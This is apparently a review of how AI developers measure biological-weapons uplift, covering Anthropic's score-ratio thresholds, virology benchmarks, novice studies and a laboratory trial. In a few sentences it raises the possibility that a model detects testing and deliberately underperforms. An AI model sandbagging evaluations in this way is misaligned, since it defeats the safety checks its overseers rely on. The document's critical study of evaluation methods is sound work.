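Anthropic said that the additional risk would be significant if the ratio of the scores was 5 or more, and that the risk would stay acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or less. It did not say what a ratio between 2.8 and 5 would mean. It also gave a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative to the threshold of 5.

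People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times as high, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as high. Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 mark, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold now called CB-1. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 had not reached that threshold.

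A rough calculation supports both decisions. Anthropic gives margins of 13 points for the internet group and Opus 4, and 11 for Sonnet 4, without explaining what they represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4, and from about 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which is entirely below 2.8. If the margins are instead estimates of the error in each average, both ranges would be wider and the case for clearing Sonnet 4 would be weaker.

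Anthropic set a lower threshold for experts. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it asked PhD-level experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. It registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal of increasing capability. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably make the protocol useless.

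The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, and their protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures. Opus 4.5 therefore missed both marks, the first very narrowly. In earlier trials, the ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4, with an average of 8.36 critical failures, and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, with 9.57.

The table also includes a later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, in which PhD-level biologists reportedly scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. The internet scores marked "about" are the assisted score divided by Anthropic's ratio.

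| Trial | Internet only | With the model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.70 |
| Acquisition plan, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.53 |
| Expert protocol, Sonnet 3.7 | about 31% | 40% | 10 | 1.32 |
| Expert protocol, Opus 4 | about 27% | 50% | 22 | 1.82 |
| Expert protocol, Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 67% | 33 | 1.97 |
| Expert trial, Mythos Preview | 37% | 64% | 27 | 1.73 |

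All these gains except Sonnet 3.7's are well above 10% of the scale, so they would meet Amazon's condition for size. Sonnet 3.7's gain was just under ten points before rounding. None of the expert results reaches Anthropic's twofold mark, and neither acquisition result reaches 2.8. Opus 4 has two different ratios because a ratio depends on the task and the participants as well as the model.

The ratio for Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the comparison group's score. Participants in that trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and with the extra time the internet-only group averaged about 34%, up from about 27%. The gain from using a model grew by almost half, from 22 points to 33, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. If the internet-only group had averaged 33% instead of about 34%, Opus 4.5 would have passed the mark.

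*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that these ratios come from small samples and that Anthropic published them without confidence intervals. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the protocol trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and also ran an uplift trial in creative biology. It judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and people using it made more critical errors. Both the apparent approach to 2 and this later decline could be noise. The decline may also have occurred because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

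### When the ratio stopped deciding the matter

Anthropic's two kinds of mark may have given conflicting results for Mythos Preview. The reported scores give a ratio of 1.73, below Opus 4.5's. But *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology protocol trial. If the task and grading were unchanged, that would meet the mark of fewer than 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5.

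Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, its upper threshold. It had never promised to treat any one of these signals as decisive, and it had described the marks for Opus 4.5 as highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. By April 2026, the experts' judgement of whole plans seems to have counted for more than the ratio. The median expert rated the uplift from Mythos Preview at 2 out of 4, and Anthropic reported that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

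Judging whole plans is closer to the real question than averaging points, but outsiders will find the cut-off harder to check because "highly uplifted" is another undefined phrase. A company also invites suspicion when it stops relying on a numerical mark just as its models begin to meet it, even if the new method is better. Anthropic had at least said in advance that it might change these marks as it learned more.

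Later decisions also relied on other comparisons. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is acceptable with its safeguards, a model that is no more capable and has similar safeguards should be acceptable too, whatever its exact uplift. This argument depends on the original judgement about Mythos Preview being right.

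The twofold mark is also less relevant now that CB-2 depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic ran human and automated evaluations before concluding that this later model could not. MCNAIR notes that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

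To test whether a model can substitute for a specialist, an evaluator needs a team with a specialist as well as the teams with the model and with only the internet. Suppose that, in a hypothetical trial, the internet-only team scores 34%, the team with the model 67% and the team with the specialist 90%. The model almost doubles the score but adds only 33 of the 56 points that the specialist adds. To rule out substitution, the evaluator would have to show that the team with the model does clearly worse than the team with the specialist, which the ratio of 1.97 between the model and internet-only scores doesn't measure.

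### Where the numbers came from

Shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4, two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, objected that readers cannot tell where Anthropic's cut-offs came from (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Deloitte's rubric is also unpublished, so outsiders don't know what a score of 25% or 63% represents.

The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether scores can exceed 100%. If they can't, no model could have reached the fivefold mark in this trial, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high as the internet group.

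Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly. The launch version of the system card, published before Ho and Berg wrote, already included the alternative mark of 0.8. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, that mark was also impossible to reach, because the internet group's 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The two marks agree exactly if the internet group scores 20% and the assisted group scores 100%, so Anthropic may have expected a weaker comparison group, though that is a guess. If "raw uplift" means the assisted group's own score, the mark would be 80%, which a model could reach and Opus 4 did not.

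Anthropic has published some of its reasoning for the marks, which it attributes to a threat analysis. It says written plans are a much weaker guide than real-world performance, and that it adopted a similar mark for them to be cautious. In the system card, it also says it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Anthropic therefore seems to have worked out roughly how much real-world uplift would be dangerous and then applied a similar number to plan scores.

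If so, the assumptions in that model matter more than any score in the trial, and Anthropic has not published them with the result. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about the rubric may be justified, since a detailed list of what makes a good plan could itself help an attacker. They doubt that this explains all the missing information. Publishing the range of possible scores would not help an attacker, and publishing the assumed number of attackers probably wouldn't either.

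Anthropic doesn't explain the twofold mark for experts any better. It gives reasons for thinking the mark is cautious, but none for choosing 2 instead of 1.5 or 3. Opus 4.5 would have triggered the signal if the mark had been 1.9.

Ho and Berg nevertheless think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. Existing evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they made it plausible enough that nobody could rule it out. A poorly explained cut-off can still lead to a sensible decision if the company treats a result just below it, such as 2.79, as a reason for caution, but it gives much less protection if the company treats that result as a pass.

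### Doubling a score does not double the chance of an attack

Anthropic's ratios compare average scores on a rubric, so a ratio of 2 doesn't mean that people are twice as likely to succeed.

If a protocol has ten necessary steps, someone who gets three right without a model and six right with it has doubled their score, but both versions fail. Someone who goes from nine to ten has improved by only 11%, but now has a protocol that might work. In the Opus 4 acquisition trial, the average score rose by a factor of about 2.5, but every plan in every group still had at least one critical failure.

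The ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose Deloitte had added 50 points that everyone earns to a 100-point rubric. The internet group would go from 25% to 50%, and the Opus 4 group from 63% to about 75%. The ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, although nobody's plan had changed. The gain as a share of the scale would also shrink, from 38% to about 25%, so Amazon's 10% rule has a milder form of the same weakness. A probability doesn't have this problem, because zero always means nobody succeeds.

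Score ratios can understate a change as well as overstate it. If the 18 possible critical failures in the expert trials were equally likely and independent, an average of 8.36 failures, as for Opus 4, would give about a 0.001% chance of avoiding all 18. An average of 5.8, as for Opus 4.5, would give about a 0.09% chance, some 70 times as high, although the average score rose by only a third. At Anthropic's mark of 4.5 failures, the chance would be about 0.6%. Real mistakes cluster, because someone who misunderstands one step will often get related steps wrong, so these figures are a crude illustration and not estimates for the trials. They show that when almost no protocols are flawless to start with, a modest rise in the average score can go with a very large relative rise in the number of flawless protocols.

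A flawless protocol is also only one part of an attack, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would apply its proposed minimum to the overall probability of success. But the paper borrows the doubling from Anthropic, which used it as a signal about scores on a written protocol. The expert trials don't show that it is also the right limit for the probability of an attack.

Researchers could learn something about how rubric scores relate to success in the lab by testing protocols for a harmless task. They could grade the protocols with the same kind of rubric and have people of similar skill carry them out. If protocols that score 67% worked twice as often as those that score 34%, the ratio of scores would be a rough guide to the ratio of success rates, at least for that task. If both nearly always failed, a developer would have to look for its cut-off much closer to the top of the scale.

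## Judging tests of biological knowledge and attack planning

Much of what developers publish about biological risk comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers can run the same questions on every new model, and the cost is modest. A new benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large uplift trial, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. (SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes many of these tests.)

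A benchmark tests the model alone, so the score doesn't measure uplift. Planning exercises come closer to measuring it, although nobody carries out the plans.

### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

A model that does badly on a good test of laboratory troubleshooting probably can't help anyone much with troubleshooting, because it can't provide knowledge it doesn't have. A high score is harder to interpret (Ho and Berg call it "highly ambiguous"), since an attack takes more than knowledge and a user may be unable to apply the model's knowledge.

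In an invented example, a developer starts with a 10% chance that its new model would give novices dangerous help. On one benchmark, 95% of models that would give such help beat experts, but so do 60% of models that wouldn't. If the new model scores below the experts, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If it scores above them, the chance rises only to 15%. Once nearly every new model beats the experts, the developer learns almost nothing from a high score.

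A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. SecureBio treats most scores as lower bounds, because a determined user with plenty of time can probably get better answers than a standard test run does. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A company might suppress a model's score on a test that decides whether the company has to add safeguards. If test questions leak, a model can memorise the answers and appear more capable than it is.

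Refusals can also make a model seem less knowledgeable than it is. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work. An evaluator who marked every refusal as wrong would have given it less than 10%. On the few questions it answered, it outscored GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released about a year later. That result may overstate its knowledge, since the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest, but the low score clearly would not have justified calling the model safe.

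### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

Developers and researchers now pay most attention to the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments. It has 322 questions, some with images. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material and tried to write questions whose answers people couldn't find online. Ho and Berg considered the test much more informative about biological risk than the other two benchmarks that developers used most.

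*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for scientific research, reports the original results. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model SecureBio had tested that had already done so. Developers have since released stronger models, so 52% is probably no longer the record.

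These scores look low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets the mark only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. If every question had five equally hard, independent statements, the experts' 22% would mean that they judged about 74% of the statements correctly, and GPT-5.5's 52% would mean that it judged about 88% correctly. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the experts, but on this assumption it judged only about a fifth more of the statements correctly. As with Anthropic's plan scores, the ratio between the scores depends heavily on the marking scheme.

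The best models get nearly half of the questions wrong, so the test can still rank them. But developers can no longer use it to clear a leading model by showing that it knows less than a virologist.

SecureBio also had three experienced scientists question GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. They found that it usually withheld detailed practical help but offered general scientific direction. They thought the model would probably be of limited value to novices but might still help experienced researchers choose a direction and identify obstacles. In one exchange, the model misread a published paper and kept defending the wrong conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. A novice might not have noticed the error, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how users would handle such mistakes.

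### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can barely distinguish between them. According to Ho and Berg, two of the three most common biological benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), were largely saturated by June 2025. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes an evaluation of 27 models in which several matched or beat experts on the biology questions in WMDP and in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team calls many biology tests "pretty much saturated".

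Some of these tests were only loosely connected to the danger even before models mastered them. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz, perhaps because WMDP's designers built it mainly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

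Saturated tests are still somewhat useful for smaller models, including open-weight ones, because a low score remains informative. For the most capable models, researchers need harder questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND looked for such questions in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still separated better models from worse. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. If they are right, an evaluator who looks only at the average score will underestimate how much the newest models have changed.

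New tests don't stay hard for long. SecureBio's World Class Biology benchmark has 96 questions that require written answers and cover knowledge only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and outperformed every expert except one who had answered just two questions. SecureBio now also tests models on tasks they carry out on a computer with biological software. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on one set of these tasks. On another set, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little, although some refusals contained part of the solution.

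### Novices with several models

Giving the questions to people is a more direct way to use these benchmarks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Earlier trials had usually given people a single model, although a real attacker could check one model's answers against another's.

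The study used eight sets of tasks. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience each typically did one long computer-based task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

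Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of correct to incorrect answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers.

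The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Computer-based design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

All-or-nothing marking affects the first two ratios. If each virology question again had five independent statements, a rise in score from 5.1% to 27.7% would mean that novices went from judging 55% of statements correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, to 77%. That is a substantial gain in knowledge, but much less than a fivefold increase.

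The long virology exercise was the exception. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this turned a search for information into a test of reading. If so, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one exercise with 15 participants, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. The exercise is still a useful warning about baselines, because someone who already has the right paper may gain much less from a model than someone who has to find it.

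Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The result is less impressive because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also had no AI, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model can match a virologist with one.

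The small number of people is another weakness. Two participants attempted each of the 60 virology questions in the study, but the same ten people did nearly all the written work, so a few unusually able or careful people could have influenced the results on several tests at once. Some participants already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

### Worse than the models alone

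On most of the benchmarks, novices with models scored lower than the best model alone. They scored 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where the best model scored 49.2%, and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, where the best model scored 60.5%. They would often have done better by copying the best model's answer, but they had no reliable way of knowing which model was best.

Zhang and colleagues think the novices may have trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't judge a technical answer may replace a correct one with a mistake when trying to verify it.

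Novices did clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. They scored 27.8%, and the best model scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found questions from the exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early, so the result is weak evidence that people and models do better together.

Most of the gain in this study probably came from the models' answers, which the novices passed on imperfectly. A developer who used the model's own score to predict what these novices could achieve would have overestimated them, in one case by a factor of two. But the gap could close without any improvement in the models if people learned to use them better, so for questions with a written answer, a cautious developer could reasonably treat the model's own score as an estimate of what a novice might soon achieve.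 This reasoning does not extend to laboratory work, where a novice has to do more than copy an answer.

The novices also had little idea when they were wrong. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. A confident mistake affects only one answer on a benchmark, but it could waste months in a project with many dependent steps.

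Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The result shows that these safeguards did little to stop novices from getting expert-level answers to technical questions about virology. The paper also infers that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but the study doesn't establish this. Participants who never mentioned a refusal may not have met one, and the virology test deliberately excludes overtly hazardous material, so the models may have answered only questions that their developers never meant to block.

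### RAND's early planning study

Two years earlier, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) had found no such gain in a study of attack planning. Fifteen teams of three played attackers and wrote plans. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and gave the others a language model as well, from the generation available in summer 2023. Experts then scored the plans.

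The teams with models did not score significantly higher. Their plans were slightly less viable on average, according to DailyAI, and no team in either group produced one that would have worked. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

The word "measurably" matters because RAND's study could have missed a substantial gain. If RAND had divided 15 teams as evenly as possible, it would have needed a gain of about one and a half standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly twice as large as the gain OpenAI's study could detect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in team members' backgrounds and approach could affect the results. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies were too limited to be conclusive.

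The study is now mainly of historical interest. It is reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but it can't rule out a moderate gain. Mouton said at the time that future models might close the gap in knowledge.

### The case that the evidence was too weak

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that research of this kind could not support claims that AI was increasing the risk of biological attacks. Such a claim would need a sound threat model (an account of how a particular kind of AI would lead to harm) and a reliable method of testing it. Peppin and colleagues found the existing threat models speculative and the methods immature.

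One review examined four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks. The earliest, from 2023, concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it involved only about a dozen students and had no comparison group. The other three, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, had comparison groups, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all of them. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail for readers to judge whether it was significant.

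In their review, Peppin and colleagues objected to the threat model mainly because information is only an early part of an attack. They knew of no experiment connecting better access to information with success at later stages. They recommended studying every stage of an attack and giving more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

This was a fair criticism of the more confident warnings of 2023. But Peppin and colleagues also said the evidence suggested that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and conducting an attack. The studies they had criticized were too weak to support that conclusion either.

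Peppin and colleagues' view of information is now out of date. They cited a US government commission that saw no significant increase in risk because models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. In a later study by Zhang and colleagues, people with the internet and up to 90 minutes per question scored about 5% on the virology test, while people who also had models scored almost 28%. Even if the relevant facts are online, a novice may not be able to find, recognise and combine them correctly.

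The evidence about planning is more mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those made without it, but Amazon's larger trial in 2026 found no material uplift in biology. The two companies used different tasks, participants, models and cut-offs, so neither result refutes the other. Peppin and colleagues' statement that no study with a comparison group had found a significant gain is now out of date, though their conclusion that the answer depends heavily on the method still holds.

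Their objection about the rest of the chain has held up best. Zhang and colleagues studied only work done on a computer, and they call its relevance to physical laboratories an urgent open question. Their study shows that models can greatly increase what novices know, but not how much that knowledge would improve an attacker's chances.

The field still relies on a few organisations. Deloitte, which graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial, had bought Gryphon Scientific the year before. SecureBio built several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have the expertise to do this work, but it makes detailed reporting more important.

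### What model reports leave out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that many system cards, or model reports, don't adequately explain how the company tested the model, what it found, or how the results affected its judgement of the danger. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks.

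Some of the missing details could reverse how a reader interprets a result. A company may report that a model beats the human average without saying whether the humans were students or specialists. It may report a low score without saying whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or received poor instructions. Companies also alter published tests. For o3, OpenAI turned multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but readers can't compare the score with earlier ones unless the company documents the change.

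Under the STREAM standard, a developer would report the number of questions, the marking method, the exact model version and any active safeguards. It would also describe the human comparison group and how those people took the test, and report how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the score is.

The most useful requirement for judging thresholds is that the developer state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it decided this before seeing the results. Readers could then notice if a developer had changed its threshold after a model reached it. The standard also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. Where publishing a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish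 that body's statement.

STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could follow it perfectly and still use an easy quiz with little connection to biological weapons, though readers would at least be able to see that. STREAM also can't help when a company publishes nothing. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological risk evaluations.

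Even when a score is well reported, it still has to be connected to a risk. This problem is the main theme of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of the field by Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia. When he asked AI models to check his draft for errors, nearly every one refused at some point because of the subject matter. Yet the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to have little trouble getting models from a year earlier to give technical answers. Newer models may be stricter, or safeguards may react more to alarming vocabulary than to how useful an answer would be to an attacker.

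SecureBio proposes making benchmark scores more meaningful by finding "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record in detail how people use a model during a laboratory trial and where its advice helped or failed them. They would look for benchmark questions that predict those successes and failures. If a newer model correctly answered questions that the older one got wrong, evaluators could estimate, without repeating the whole trial, how much more it would help people. The estimate would depend on people using the new model in much the same way as the old one. Researchers would also first need laboratory trials large enough to show which questions matter.

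## Judging laboratory trials and the dispute over hands-on skill

Unlike benchmarks and written plans, laboratory trials require participants to do the work themselves. The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial whose result Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. Novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when its result came out in February 2026, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

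### Eight weeks in the laboratory

From late June to late August 2025, 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters.

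Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three formed the "core" sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The last column shows the highest ratio any model could have achieved, which is 100% divided by the internet group's success rate.

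| Task | Internet only | With models | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 5.6 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 8.3 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 14 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 15 |

No model could have doubled the success rate at the two easiest tasks, because more than half of the internet group already managed them.

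The models still seem to have helped most with growing cells. The gain of about 14 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for the number of outcomes they tested, so this result is suggestive but not firm. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

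The apparent gain in producing the virus, from 12% of people without models to 18% of people with them, is harder to interpret. People could attempt that task only after they had grown cells successfully, and more people with models had done so. Among those who had, about 26% with models and 21% without produced the virus, so much of the overall gap may come from the earlier task.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks in the table's first five rows into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of the steps, more people succeeded with models than without. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent tests would be, because the same people attempted every step, and someone who completed a late step had usually completed the earlier ones. The finding makes it more likely that models helped people make progress, but it doesn't show that those people would have finished with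 more time.

### What the interval leaves open

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances of completing the tasks by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

In absolute terms, the result is more reassuring. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without them, with a rough 95% interval from a ten-point loss to a seven-point gain. The trial therefore rules out the ten-point gain that Amazon's rule requires, but not a doubling of the success rate, which would be a gain of only 6.6 points.

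To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62.)

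Anthropic has set thresholds of twofold and fivefold gains for scores on written work. If a developer applied those thresholds to laboratory tasks, the trial's pooled estimate would probably rule out a fivefold gain but not a twofold one. The interval is nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and if the whole distribution has that shape, there is roughly a 13% chance that the true ratio is above two. A developer therefore could not use the trial to claim with 95% confidence that its model provides less than a twofold gain.

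For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio is above 1 even though fewer people finished the sequence with AI models than without them, because the calculation also uses results from the other tasks. Whether including those results improves the estimate depends on how similar the tasks are. If AI models are good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at choosing pieces of DNA, success at the first task is weak evidence about the second.

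The 1.42 figure applies to a single laboratory task, not to an attack. Gains at successive stages multiply, so the same gain at each of three independent stages would multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.9, well above a twofold cut-off. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, but with only nine successes in total, it could hardly have detected it.

An attacker would also face obstacles that the participants didn't. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask participants to use their own product from one task in the next. Success rates outside the trial would probably be lower for both groups. How the ratio between those rates would change is less clear, because nobody in the trial used a model to help with those obstacles.

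### How many people a trial would need

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. On those assumptions, 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The internet group's success rate was about a third of the expected rate.

The usual approximate formula for comparing two success rates shows how much this matters. Here *p*₁ is the rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% standard for statistical significance, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gain:

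people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this becomes

7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 317

so a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. The table repeats the calculation for other gains, always starting from 6.6%.

| True ratio | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
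|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 9.4% | About 1,500 |
| 2 | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 3 | 19.8% | About 100 |
| 5 | 33% | About 32 |

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold gain but much too small to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues similarly estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate.

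They also tested only whether models improved performance, not whether models worsened it. With this one-sided test, about 250 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. To rule out a doubling when the model makes no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below two.

METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior authors, thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding and that money is not the main reason larger trials are rare. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR estimates for the LAB-Bench benchmark, but took four people more than a year of full-time work. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

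Trials are also slow. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. It accepts that this works only if a company can still strengthen the safeguards after release, which developers of open-weight models can't do.

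### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In a much smaller study from December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Ethan Romero-Severson and his co-authors asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had experience of such work. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and everyone could try twice.

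On the first attempt, three people with the model finished all three days, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished, but tests confirmed the protein for only three and two of them, respectively. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any difference between the groups.

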